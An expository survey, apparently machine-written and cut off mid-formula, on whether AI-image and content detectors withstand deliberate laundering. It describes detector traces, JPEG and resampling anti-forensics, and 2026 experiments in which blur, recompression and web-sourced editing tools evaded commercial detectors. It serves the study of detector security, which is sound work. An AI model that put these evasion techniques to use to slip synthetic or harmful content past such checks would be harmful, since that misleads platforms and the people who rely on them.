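# Whether AI content detectors withstand deliberate post-processing

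## What AI content detectors measure and how processing can defeat them

An AI content detector is a program that scores an image, video, recording or text and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Depending on the detector, a high score means that a machine probably made the content, that it carries a hidden mark, or that it is harmful. Social networks, newsrooms, universities and AI companies use detectors to label synthetic pictures, check where a file came from, or hold back dangerous material before anyone receives it.

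Someone can process AI-generated content until a detector misses it, while people still see, hear or read the same thing. This practice is laundering, and the person who does it is the evader. How well laundering works depends a good deal on what the detector measures.

### Kinds of detector

Most detectors of AI images classify them by low-level traces, which are statistical patterns that a camera, a generator or a codec (the method that compresses a file) leaves in pixels or audio samples and that people do not notice. To build such a classifier, a researcher collects authentic and generated images, computes features from the pixels and trains a program to separate the two groups. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Image Detection*, call these detectors passive because they depend on whatever the generator leaves in the image. One detector in their comparison converts the image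 to greyscale, splits it into frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to pixel-to-pixel detail, and runs a logistic regression on the result.

Some classifiers detect implausible content instead. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) distinguishes physical integrity (whether the shadows and perspective agree), semantic integrity (whether the content fits its context and other sources) and digital integrity (whether the patterns from the file's processing history are intact). In 2020, methods that tested digital integrity were by far the most common, because forgers had become good at avoiding physical mistakes. Many newer detectors use features from a large pretrained vision model, and those features respond partly to texture and partly to what the picture shows.

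A watermark reader works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates by having it hide a signal, often a string of bits, in everything it makes. The reader extracts a string from a suspect image, counts the mismatches with the correct string, and flags the image if there are few enough. Guo and colleagues explain that the operator can fix the false-alarm rate in advance, assuming that the correct string is random. Suppose the string has 32 bits and the reader allows up to four mismatches. Each bit from an unmarked image matches with probability 1/2, so the chance of a false alarm is (1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960) / 2³², or about one in 100,000. Classifiers that look for traces of generation seldom come with such a guarantee because, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out, the patterns they rely on can appear in human work by coincidence.

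Matchers compare a file with a list of known files using a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes one such system, Take It Down, a service for people whose sexual images date from before they were 18. The reporter's device computes the hash, so the picture never leaves it, and partner platforms check new uploads against the database of hashes. A matcher cannot identify a new file because the list contains nothing to match it.

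Finally, classifiers of harmful meaning score what the content expresses, such as a threat or instructions for making a weapon. AI companies run them on users' requests and on the model's answers. Laundering has to take a different form against these classifiers. Slightly blurring a picture of abuse may erase the generator's trace, but the picture still shows abuse, and a good classifier should still flag it.

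### Why a generator leaves traces

A camera leaves traces in the photographs it takes. Each element of the sensor records only one range of wavelengths, and the camera fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. Verdoliva explains that this interpolation gives every photograph a faint periodic correlation. The sensor also adds noise, and the camera then compresses the file. A generated image lacks these camera traces but has others from the process that generated it.

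Part of that history is upsampling, in which a generator turns a small grid of numbers into a large grid of pixels by spreading the values out, filling the gaps and passing the result through learned filters. Durall and colleagues found that the two common ways of upsampling both distort the spectrum of the finished image, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) recounts. They could tell fakes from photographs with a classifier that received only a one-dimensional summary of the spectrum. In many generators, the distortion appears as sharp peaks with periods of 4, 8 or 16 samples, according to *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025).

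The decoder leaves a trace too. Many current systems use latent diffusion, which composes the image as a compressed code and then has a decoder turn the code into pixels. The decoder is one half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, studied a consequence of this design. An image that came out of a decoder already lies close to the set of images that the decoder can produce, so a second trip through the same autoencoder hardly changes it. A photograph moves further. Pandey measured the movement as

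s = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v)))),

where v is the image, R(v) is its copy after the round trip, φ is a numerical description of an image from a pretrained vision model, and cos is the similarity of two such descriptions. A high s means little movement and points to a generated image.

With the threshold set to flag 5% of authentic photographs, this score caught 94–100% of the images from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion when Pandey used each generator's exact decoder. With near-identical versions of those decoders, it caught only 7–42%. The developers of one generator had published two autoencoders with slightly different weights, and in one comparison the score caught 7% of the images with one autoencoder and 100% of the same images with the other. Pandey found the matching version only after the planned test had failed.

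The autoencoder also explains why sensor noise is missing. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, treat a photograph x as a scene s plus random noise n. The short code z has room for the scene and very little room for the noise. The decoder's best guess is therefore roughly the average of all the images that share the code, E[x | z], and averaging cancels the noise. By the law of total variance,

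Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)],

and the noise sits in the last term, which the rebuilt image lacks. The output has less power at high frequencies, where sensor noise dominates. The argument assumes that the code holds almost no information about the noise, which is an approximation, but the measurements fit it. When Nebioglu and colleagues examined the untouched background of partly edited pictures, the autoencoder pass alone accounted for 97% of the shift in the spectrum.

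The traces that generators leave change as generators do. *S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that newer models have largely suppressed the regular spectral patterns of earlier generative adversarial networks, but *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) identifies an upturn at the very end of the spectrum that persists across various generators. Detectors have therefore usually had some trace to find, but one tied to a fixed pattern becomes less reliable on newer generators.

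### Why ordinary processing removes them

JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into frequencies and rounds the results, most coarsely at the high frequencies, because people hardly miss fine detail. Low-level traces are by definition detail that people do not notice, and many sit at these same high frequencies, so rounding removes them first. *FAIR* (2026) describes compression as a low-pass filter for this reason. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, with much the same effect. Resizing computes new pixels from old ones, which shifts or smears any pattern with a fixed period, and the image is no longer the decoder's own output.

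In Pandey's experiments, resizing an image once and re-saving it as a JPEG, or just blurring it mildly, lowered the detection rate of classifiers trained on the autoencoder trace by 19–27 percentage points. The rate fell by at most 8 points for a detector that drew on more semantic features of the image.

A detector that accepts soft photographs as authentic will also accept some fakes that have been softened. The classifier could instead treat smoothness as a sign of a fake, and Pandey tried something close to this by leaving blurred photographs out of the authentic training examples. One version of the detector then caught 8.6 points more fakes on a standard benchmark, but it also flagged 39.9% of slightly degraded authentic photographs, up from 4.0%.

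### What counts as an attack

Forensic researchers had terms for this before today's image generators existed. Counter-forensics studies how people can deliberately mislead forensic analysis of media. *Counter-Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2012) formally defines when a forensic algorithm is vulnerable. Let decide(I) be the class that the algorithm assigns to an image I, such as "authentic" or "manipulated". The algorithm is vulnerable if some processing step turns I into J = attack(I) so that decide(J) ≠ decide(I), subject to two constraints.

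The semantic constraint requires I and J to mean the same thing. Böhme and Kirchner formalize this by assuming a distance between an image and the scene N it depicts, real or imaginary, and requiring |dist(I, N) − dist(J, N)| < d for some small tolerance d. Without this constraint, replacing the image with a different picture could count as defeating any detector. The computational constraint requires a non-negligible chance of finding the attack within a given amount of computation, which rules out attacks that exist in theory but are impractical to find.

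The definition also applies to watermark readers and content filters, since `decide` can be any classifier. It covers both an evader who makes a generated image pass as authentic and one who processes an authentic image so that the detector reports it as AI-generated, which is a reversal.

Böhme and Kirchner then draw three distinctions:

- **Robustness and security.** Robustness is reliability under legitimate processing: the detector still works after a newspaper shrinks a picture for its website. Security is reliability against someone who is hiding something: the detector still works after an evader picks a filter because it erases the pattern in question.
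- **Post-processing and integrated attacks.** A post-processing attack alters a finished file, for instance by compressing it again. An integrated attack changes how the file comes into being, for instance through modified camera firmware that never writes the trace.
- **Targeted and universal attacks.** A targeted attack exploits a weakness of one algorithm, as when an evader adds irregularity to a resizing step to hide from a test for regular resizing patterns. A universal attack is meant to work against unknown algorithms too, as heavy compression often does.

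Robustness is necessary for security but not sufficient. Most experimenters plot accuracy against compression strength, and Böhme and Kirchner accept these plots as a guide to average reliability but warn that they do not establish worst-case reliability. Which processing counts as legitimate also depends on the setting. An insurer may accept a compressed photograph by email, but if the sender claims that it is the camera's raw file, compression artefacts are evidence against the claim. An evader who compresses a file heavily therefore gives up the chance to pass it off as an original.

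An integrated attack is harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering in generators than it was in cameras. Durall and colleagues proposed adding a term to a generator's training objective that penalises any departure from the spectrum of real images. A developer might add this term only to improve the pictures, but it would still remove the trace that the detector relies on.

Böhme and Kirchner call an attack ε-reliable if the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between authentic and laundered images is at most ε. At ε = 0, the two follow the same distribution, so no detector can tell them apart from the file alone. Nobody can compute ε in practice, because nobody has the distribution of all authentic images. Attackers and investigators both use simplified models of images, and an attack succeeds until someone builds a detector on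 a better model.

### What the evader knows

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge. For detectors, four levels are useful.

The least informed evader knows only that some detector exists. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) assumes such an opponent, who cannot inspect the detector or query it repeatedly and so uses common processing such as compression or blur. A more skilled evader with the same limited knowledge can train a substitute detector, compute an adversarial perturbation (a small change designed to make a particular classifier err) against it, and hope that the change also works against the real detector.

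An evader who can submit files and receive a yes-or-no answer can search by trial and error, though each answer reveals very little. If the detector also returns its score, the evader can see whether each change helped, which makes the search much easier to direct. An evader who has the whole model can instead compute its gradients, which give, for every pixel, the direction of change that lowers the score.

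An operator can hide the score and limit queries, but this protects some detectors more than others. *Déjà VAE* belongs to a family of methods that test an image with a generator's own autoencoder. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that for the training-free methods in this family, the autoencoder is effectively the classifier, so an evader who made the image with it already has full access. Böhme and Kirchner were sceptical of secrecy in general, because its advantages are temporary and a method that helps to convict someone in open court must be open to independent experts.

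### Damage that nobody intends

Much of the processing that weakens detectors is not intended to evade them. *INSIGHT* (2025) reports that social networks and messaging services shrink uploads, re-encode them (decode the file and compress it again), reduce colour detail and apply filters. Platforms also routinely strip the metadata that might have shown where a file came from. These losses accumulate when people download and repost a video. The survey *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists the survival of forensic signals under processing as one of five assumptions that detectors tacitly rely on.

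A platform may process files with the same operations an evader uses, so it is often impossible to tell from the file alone whether somebody altered it to avoid detection. A platform applies its settings to everything and never checks the result against a detector, whereas an evader can try several versions and keep the one that passes. A test that only imitates platforms therefore measures robustness to routine processing and will tend to overstate security against deliberate evasion. Unlike a lone evader, platforms also process authentic files, which shifts the detector scores of those files as well.

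### Measuring success and failure

An invented example illustrates how the usual measures work. A detector scores 100 authentic photographs and 10 AI images. Someone then processes the AI images to evade detection, and the detector scores them again.

| Score | Authentic photographs | AI images before laundering | AI images after laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
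| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of targeted content that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other content that it flags. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags nine of the ten AI images both before and after laundering, a TPR of 90%. It also flags ten of the 100 photographs, an FPR of 10%. An operator who cannot accept so many false alarms might raise the threshold to 0.93, which only one photograph exceeds. The TPR at this threshold, called the TPR at 1% FPR, is 80% before laundering and 10% after.

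The attack success rate is the share of initially detected items that the detector no longer flags after laundering. At the strict threshold, the detector flagged eight images before laundering and missed seven of them afterward, so the rate is 87.5%. At the loose threshold, it is zero. An attack success rate therefore means little without the threshold used.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a random fake scores above a random real item, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The example has 10 × 100 = 1,000 pairs of an AI image and a photograph. Before laundering, the AI image scores higher in 800 + 98 + 90 = 988 pairs, for an AUC of 0.988. After laundering, it scores higher in 100 + 784 + 90 = 974 pairs, for an AUC of 0.974. The AUC barely changes even though the operator now misses seven of the eight AI images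 caught before laundering.

*Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) writes AUC as ∫₀¹ TPR(FPR⁻¹(u)) du, which integrates the true-positive rate over every false-positive rate u from 0 to 1. False-positive rates from 0 to 0.01 can contribute at most 0.01 to AUC, so a detector could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUC of nearly 0.99. Anyone who accuses people based on a detector's flag needs it to work in that range.

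Real detectors show the same gap. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten text, includes FastDetectGPT, which judges a text by how probable it is under a language model. On text straight from a language model, the detector had an AUC of 0.990 and a TPR at 1% FPR of 91.2%. On human text that a language model had rewritten, the AUC was still 0.874, but the TPR at 1% FPR was only 30.8%.

A detector with a good AUC can also perform poorly because its threshold is badly placed. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested an image detector with an AUC of 0.81 that caught only 12% of generated images at its default threshold, because nearly all images, real and generated, scored below it. Moving the threshold could fix some of that. When they tested ready-made detectors on images altered by chains of mostly ordinary edits, the average AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.54. Moving the threshold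 could do little there, because the scores separated generated images from real ones only slightly better than chance.

A detector's measured performance also depends on how its threshold was set. Some researchers report accuracy at whichever threshold best separates the test images, which an operator can't know in advance. Pandey set thresholds on authentic photographs alone, which is closer to an operator's position, but these thresholds did not carry over to processed files. After one recompression, the classifiers trained on the autoencoder trace flagged 15–19% of authentic photographs, against a target of 5%. An FPR of 1% can therefore be relied on only for authentic content like that used to set the threshold.

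*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which deals with academic peer review, recommends reporting the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, along with the assumed share of violators, because the proportion of flags that are correct depends on that share. It also recommends test cases in which people know a detector is running and take easy steps to defeat it.

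## Hiding JPEG compression and resizing in photographs

The first forensic programs for digital photographs looked for signs of editing, long before anyone needed to detect AI images. Between about 2005 and 2013, researchers published ways to tell whether someone had compressed or resized a picture, then ways to hide the evidence, and then ways to detect the hiding.

A picture's processing history can be evidence. For example, JPEG traces in a supposedly raw file show that it is not raw. Forgers usually have to scale or rotate whatever they paste into a photograph, so signs of resizing in one region suggest that the region came from elsewhere.

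### The gaps that JPEG leaves

For each block of pixels, JPEG computes 64 numbers called coefficients, one for each frequency, from the block's average brightness to its finest detail. The encoder divides each coefficient c by a step size q, rounds the result and stores the whole number. Whoever opens the file gets back

ĉ = q · round(c/q).

With a quantization step of q = 10, JPEG rounds the coefficients 7, 12 and 18 to 10, 10 and 20. Each frequency has its own step, and stronger compression uses larger steps.

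The effect remains when someone saves the picture in another format. An analyst can cut it into blocks again, recompute the coefficients and plot a histogram for one frequency. The histogram has a smooth peak centred on zero if the photograph has never been a JPEG, but if it has, there are spikes at multiples of q, and the analyst can read the step size from their spacing. Böhme and Kirchner explain that the gaps between the spikes are not quite empty because the decoder rounds pixels to whole numbers, which shifts the recomputed coefficients slightly. These shifts are usually too small to close the gaps, even when q is only 2.

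Compression also causes small jumps in brightness where blocks meet, because the encoder rounds each block separately. According to *Countering anti-JPEG compression forensics* (Li, Luo and Huang, 2012), most JPEG forensics relied on the gaps or these jumps.

### Filling the gaps with noise

In 2010, Stamm, Liu and colleagues published an attack that fills the gaps. In photographs that have never been compressed, the coefficients of almost every frequency roughly follow a Laplace distribution,

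f(c) = (λ/2) · exp(−λ|c|),

which is a sharp peak at zero that falls away exponentially on both sides. The parameter λ controls how quickly it falls. The heights of the spikes still follow this curve after compression, so an evader can estimate λ from them.

The attack then adds random noise to each coefficient. With q = 10, the coefficients piled up at 10 spread out between 5 and 15, in the proportions the curve predicts. If λ is 0.1, values near 5 are about 2.7 times as common as values near 15. The coefficient for average brightness follows no such simple curve, so the attack spreads its values evenly.

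The attack smooths the histogram but doesn't restore the photograph's lost detail. The coefficients 7 and 12 both became 10, and the compressed file doesn't record their original values, so the attack might turn them into 12 and 6.

Stamm and colleagues tested the attack on 244 images. They used a leading program for estimating JPEG step sizes and counted an image as previously compressed if the program found any step larger than 1. Böhme and Kirchner report that, after the attack, the program identified 4% of the images saved at JPEG quality 90, 7% at quality 70 and 18% at quality 50. They expected it to catch nearly all of them without the attack, but Stamm and colleagues' paper gave no baseline. It also gave no false-positive rate, so the program might flag at least 4% of photographs that were never compressed.

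The publication gave even less evidence on image quality. Its only figure was a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 41.6 decibels for one picture. PSNR compares two versions of an image and equals 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between their pixels. A higher value means a closer match, and 41.6 decibels corresponds to a typical difference of about two brightness levels out of 255.

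The same group dealt with the block edges separately. They smoothed the picture with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, then added a little noise. Against one detector of block edges, this worked better than the best existing methods for making the blocks less visible, at least at quality 70 and above. A stronger version could hide compression that people would plainly notice, but it failed at extreme settings such as quality 10.

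Böhme and Kirchner doubted that this second result would generalise. People who hide messages inside JPEG files had already tried to suppress block edges, but their method worked only against the measure of blockiness it was designed to reduce, and analysts could easily detect it with another measure.

### Detecting the added noise

The noise has to follow the histogram that it repairs, and this gave analysts a way to find it. Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011), in *Countering JPEG anti-forensics*, compressed each suspect image again at a range of quality settings and measured how noisy the results were. The three coefficients from the earlier example show why this can work:

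| Stage | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Third coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| After JPEG with q = 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| After the attack adds noise | 12 | 6 | 17 |
| Compressed again with q = 3 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Compressed again with q = 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The attack keeps each coefficient within half a step of its spike, because otherwise the histogram would have the wrong shape. Compressing the picture again with the original step therefore rounds every coefficient back to its spike and removes the noise, while a much finer step preserves most of it. An analyst can try a series of settings and look for the point where the noise suddenly drops, which also indicates how strong the original compression was.

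This method detected 97% of the attacked images and accurately estimated their original quality setting. *Revealing the trace of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* (Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro, 2013) presents a later version that does not depend on which table of step sizes the encoder used. Its average accuracy was 93%, or above 99% excluding nearly lossless files. Those are harder to detect because their steps are small, so the attack adds very little noise.

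These are strong results, but an average accuracy of 93% would be too low for screening a large collection. Suppose the detector misclassifies 7% of attacked pictures and 7% of unattacked ones, and that 10 pictures in 1,000 have been attacked. It would then flag about nine of the attacked pictures and about 69 of the others.

Lai and Böhme found another weakness, also in 2011, and built a detector that exploited it. Strong compression often rounds every coefficient of a high frequency to zero. Under the Laplace curve, the chance that a coefficient rounds to zero is 1 − exp(−λq/2), which keeps rising as λ rises. If all the coefficients are zero, no value of λ fits best, so the attack cannot calculate how much noise to add.

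Lai and Böhme then made a modest repair to the attack by filling in the missing estimates, and their first detector, which had caught the earlier version, could no longer detect it. They built a second detector using calibration, a technique for finding hidden messages. Calibration estimates what an image's statistics would be without the suspected processing, typically by cropping a few pixels so that the JPEG blocks no longer line up, and compares the estimate with the image itself. The new detector caught the repaired attack. The experiments used two sets of 800 greyscale images that had never been compressed or resized.

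### The cost in image quality

Some of the damage can be calculated. If coefficients lie evenly within each step of size q, rounding them causes an average squared error of q²/12. The attack then adds independent noise with the same spread, which contributes another q²/12, so the attacked picture is about twice as far from the original, in squared error, as the compressed picture. Both terms grow with the square of the step size, so hiding heavy compression damages the picture more than hiding light compression.

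In *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics* (2011), Valenzise and colleagues described how the distortion caused by hiding compression depends on the step size and the statistics of the image. They also tried a version of the attack designed to be less visible, but it did not completely conceal the compression. They concluded that anti-forensic methods are "bound to leave characteristic traces".

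The word "bound" is too strong for their experiments, which covered one family of attacks. Other researchers soon found better ones. In *A variational approach to JPEG anti-forensics*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2013) removed block edges by reducing the image's total variation, which is roughly the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Valenzise and colleagues had used total variation to measure noisiness, so this attack reduced the kind of quantity their detector relied on. Fan and colleagues then adjusted the image further to defeat a detector based on calibration.

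Another attack, in *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality*, first removes the block edges, then uses the partly recovered detail to decide how much noise each area needs. It then smooths the coefficient histogram by solving an assignment problem to find which coefficients should move to which values with the least visible damage. More rounds of correction bring the statistics used by detectors back to normal. The method defeated existing detectors of both JPEG compression and anti-forensic processing, with a loss of image quality that its developers called "reasonable".

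*JPEG anti-forensics using non-parametric DCT quantization noise estimation and natural image statistics* describes a method that smooths the histogram without assuming a Laplace curve or any other particular shape. The method also adjusts the picture to pass the detectors and fit a general statistical model of photographs. An analyst can therefore no longer rely on the errors that come from fitting one simple curve.

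Evaders had therefore reduced the drawbacks of hiding JPEG compression without eliminating them. The later attacks also had an advantage, because their designers could test them against detectors that were already published. Their success in those tests doesn't show whether they would evade detectors built to catch them.

### Why resizing leaves a pattern

Suppose a program uses simple interpolation to enlarge a row of three pixels, with brightness 10, 20 and 40, to five pixels. The new row is 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40. The second and fourth pixels are exactly the averages of their neighbours, but the middle pixel is 20 while its neighbours average 22.5. In a longer row, every second pixel could be predicted exactly from its neighbours.

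In 2005, Popescu and Farid based a test on this regularity. Their method estimates how each pixel depends on its neighbours and maps where the prediction fits well. In a resized picture, the fit gets better and worse at regular intervals. A Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, shows this repetition as sharp peaks. Other scale factors and rotations produce more complicated patterns than the doubled row, but many still repeat. Repetition makes a pattern easier to detect because evidence from many cycles adds up, while the picture's content tends to average out.

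*Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images* (Kirchner and Böhme, 2008) describes a method that targets the repetition directly. The method divides the picture into broad areas and fine detail. For the fine detail, it randomly makes small shifts in the positions from which it computes new pixels, so that the prediction errors no longer line up. These shifts make sharp edges look jagged, so the method uses an edge detector to reduce them there. It resizes the broad areas in the ordinary way and then applies a median filter, which disrupts the remaining pattern because its output is not a weighted sum of the neighbouring pixels. Finally, it adds the two parts together.

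In experiments with up to 200 images, at a false-positive rate of 1%, detectors easily caught ordinary rotation, enlargement and moderate shrinking. After the attack, they caught only 10–20% of cases. For scaling, the PSNR between the attacked image and a normally resized copy was 30 to 40 decibels, with the most damage when the picture shrank. For rotation, it was about 40 decibels. The typical pixel therefore differed by between two and a half and eight brightness levels. Because the comparison copy had already been resized, this difference came from the hiding alone.

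Hiding an edit can reduce image quality less when the evader also makes the edit. Cao and colleagues studied contrast adjustment, which leaves gaps and spikes in the histogram of pixel brightness because the program rounds the adjusted values to whole numbers. They added noise before this rounding. At a 5% false-positive rate, a detector that had caught every adjusted image caught none after the attack. The PSNR was about 47.5 decibels, a typical difference of roughly one brightness level. Someone who receives the finished picture has to add noise to values that are already rounded, so the quality is slightly worse because the two errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

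### Traces of the hiding

A median filter leaves a pattern of its own. Neighbouring pixels have overlapping neighbourhoods, so the same middle value often comes up several times in a row. For example, a filter that takes three pixels at a time turns the row 3, 9, 5, 4, 6 into 5, 5, 5. Several groups had built detectors for median filtering by 2012, but Böhme and Kirchner knew of no one who had tested them on the traces left by the resizing attack.

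Evaders then had a reason to hide the median filter as well. In *Hiding Traces of Median Filtering in Digital Images*, Fontani and Barni developed a way to conceal it from leading detectors while preserving the filtered picture's quality. Zeng and colleagues looked for peaks in a Fourier transform to detect one method of hiding median filtering, much as Popescu and Farid had done to detect resizing.

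A further layer of hiding can also improve the picture, as *Median Filtered Image Quality Enhancement and Anti-Forensics via Variational Deconvolution* shows. Its method partly reverses the blur from the filter, guided by a model of what photographs normally look like. This makes the picture resemble an unfiltered photograph, which both improves its quality and hides the filtering. The step can recover some of the lost quality, but it doesn't undo the damage from the original edit or restore detail that the filter destroyed.

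Even a reliable detector of median filtering wouldn't prove that someone meant to deceive. Fontani and Barni point out that people use the filter for harmless purposes as well as malicious ones. Photographers, for example, may use it to remove noise. The sudden drop in noise that Valenzise and colleagues looked for is stronger evidence of deception, because few innocent edits would fill the gaps in a JPEG histogram so carefully.

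Analysts also improved their tests for resizing. *Robust Resampling Detection in Digital Images* reported that resizing a picture several times and applying a variant of the median filter hid the traces well from existing methods. An improved detector held up better against some of the attacks, but not all. In *Information-Theoretic Bounds of Resampling Forensics*, Pasquini and Böhme (2017) calculated the statistical distance between a one-dimensional signal and a shrunken copy of it, and found evidence of traces other than the periodic one. An evader who removes only the periodic trace may therefore still leave detectable ones. But they analyzed simplified signals, and a difference that exists in theory can be too faint to use on a single photograph.

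### Putting back a missing trace

Editing often destroys the periodic pattern that a camera leaves when it fills in missing colours. Its absence suggests that someone has altered the picture, so an evader sometimes needs to add the pattern back.

Kirchner and Böhme developed a method that computes the smallest change needed to make an edited image fit the camera's interpolation pattern again. They tested it on 1,000 images whose pattern they had first erased with a median filter. Before they applied the method, a single threshold on the pattern's strength separated every original from every filtered image, but afterwards all 1,000 filtered images passed as originals.

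However, Böhme and Kirchner found that the attacked pictures tended to score higher for the restored pattern than real photographs did, probably because a real camera processes the image further after filling in the colours, which weakens the pattern. An analyst who tests only whether the pattern is strong enough would accept all of these forgeries. To find them, the analyst would have to suspect this kind of attack and check whether the pattern is stronger than in authentic photographs.

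## AI-image detectors after blur, noise and recompression

The attacks on JPEG and resizing forensics required attackers to understand the tests they wanted to defeat. Two experiments from 2026 tested AI-image detectors against ordinary edits, such as blur, noise and recompression, chosen without knowing how the detectors work. Detection dropped sharply in both, but the size of the drop depends on the detector, the images and the number of attempts the evader gets.

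### Seven commercial detectors

Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) tests seven commercial online detectors. The test began with 1,563 authentic images in eight classes. In four classes, five image generators edited each authentic image, for example by denting a car, doubling the prices on a receipt or placing a food delivery at a front door. In the other four, which included restaurant food and news photographs, the generators made new images from written descriptions of the originals. This produced 7,815 AI images.

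Each detector returned a score between 0 and 1, and Succinct Labs counted an image as flagged if its score was above 0.5. Before any laundering, TruthScan caught 95% of the AI images, AI or Not 94% and Resemble 81%. The other four detectors caught between 36% and 49%, so their detection rates had less room to fall.

Succinct Labs then applied a fixed chain of ordinary edits, in a mild and a strong version, to images from the two generators whose output was hardest to detect. It assumed an evader who has at most a phone's computing power and doesn't know which detector is in use, but can choose the generator and edit strength to suit the type of fraud. Detection rates fell from 98% to 36% for TruthScan, from 90% to 11% for Resemble, and from 90% to 13% for AI or Not.

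The paper's summary gives those six figures without naming the generator or the strength of the edits. They can't be averages over all five generators, because Resemble's average was 81%. For one of the two generators, the mild edits left detection rates too low to be useful in nearly every class, while for the other, TruthScan lost accuracy but remained usable even after the strong edits.

Succinct Labs registered its hypothesis publicly in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. The hypothesis was that for every class of image there is a generator and a strength p such that

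E[d(p(i)) − d(i)] < 0 for every detector d,

where d(i) is the score for an image i and p(i) is the edited image. In words, the average score falls. This is a modest claim, since a detector whose scores all slipped from 0.99 to 0.95 would satisfy it and still flag every image. It held in seven of the eight classes. In the class of damaged cars, one detector's scores rose slightly, though that detector had been catching only 2% of those images. Taken literally, the hypothesis failed, because it covered every class.

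The shifts in the other classes were far too large to be due to chance. Even the smallest class, with 85 images, had enough to detect a shift of just over half a standard deviation, and the shifts for the three best detectors often exceeded five standard deviations.

A more serious limitation is that Succinct Labs did not edit any authentic photographs, so the experiment can't show how many would be wrongly flagged after the same blur and recompression. On unedited photographs, TruthScan's false-positive rate was below 5% in every class, while Resemble's reached 19% in one. An operator might lower the threshold from 0.5 to recover the lost detections, but without false-positive rates for edited photographs, they couldn't tell how many more authentic ones would be flagged.

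For one generator's images, the company also tried combining the seven detectors by taking their highest, average or lowest score. All three combinations had a lower AUC after the edits. The lowest-score version fell below chance even after the mild edits, which means edited fakes tended to score lower than untouched photographs, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Comparing edited fakes with untouched photographs is fair for an insurer that receives original photographs from honest customers, but it may overstate the drop in AUC for a platform that also recompresses authentic pictures.

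Succinct Labs has a commercial interest in detectors looking weak, because it develops software for cryptographic proofs and concludes that "we should prove what is real" instead of detecting fakes. It published its images, code and scores, so anyone can check the measured drop. The experiment covered two generators and one chain of edits, which one detector partly withstood, so it does not establish the company's broader conclusion that better classifiers are unlikely to solve the problem.

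### Editing advice from the web

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WildFakeToolBench*, asked what someone with no expertise could do with public advice. They collected 220 web pages from sources such as forums, photography blogs and software sites. Some pages discussed evading detectors, and others explained how to make a picture look more like a photograph. A language model extracted 204 methods from the pages, merged the duplicates and wrote a small program for each remaining method. Of these programs, 156 passed checks that they ran and did not badly distort a test image. None needed a graphics processor, and the language model wrote them without feedback from any detector.

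The 105 test images came from giving 21 prompts to five generators. Li and colleagues ran every tool on every image and submitted the results to six detectors. Four were vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. One of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, is a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict. The other two detectors, Community Forensics and AIDE, are conventional classifiers.

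| Detector | AI images caught before editing, of 105 | Success rate of the average tool | Success rate of the strongest tool | Strongest of six standard edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 3% | 46% | 7% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 5% | 25% | 12% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 12% | 47% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 22% | 67% | 34% |
| Community Forensics | 48 | 22% | 96% | 42% |
| AIDE | 85 | 23% | 100% | 55% |

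Community Forensics had already missed more than half of the test images, and its success rates leave those misses out.

The last column shows the best result from six image-processing methods from the research literature, such as noise and blur. A developer who tested FakeVLM only with these would have seen an evasion rate of at most 7% and might have thought the detector secure. For each detector, between 3 and 25 of the web tools achieved higher evasion rates than any of the six methods. So the usual robustness tests can miss weaknesses that public advice exposes.

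Most of the advice was nevertheless poor. The average tool failed on at least three-quarters of the images against every detector, and on about 97% against FakeVLM. A tool that worked on one detector often failed on another. For example, one tool succeeded on 25% of images against SIDA-13B but only 4% against FakeVLM. An evader therefore can't tell which tool to choose without knowing which detector is in use.

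### How many attempts the figures allow

Even the figures for single tools assume several attempts. For each tool and image, a language model proposed five settings, from very light to very strong, and the tool succeeded if any of the five results passed as authentic. Suppose the published success rate is S and the five settings have individual success rates p₁ to p₅. The chance that at least one works can't exceed their sum, and it can't be lower than any one of them, so

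S/5 ≤ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)/5 ≤ S.

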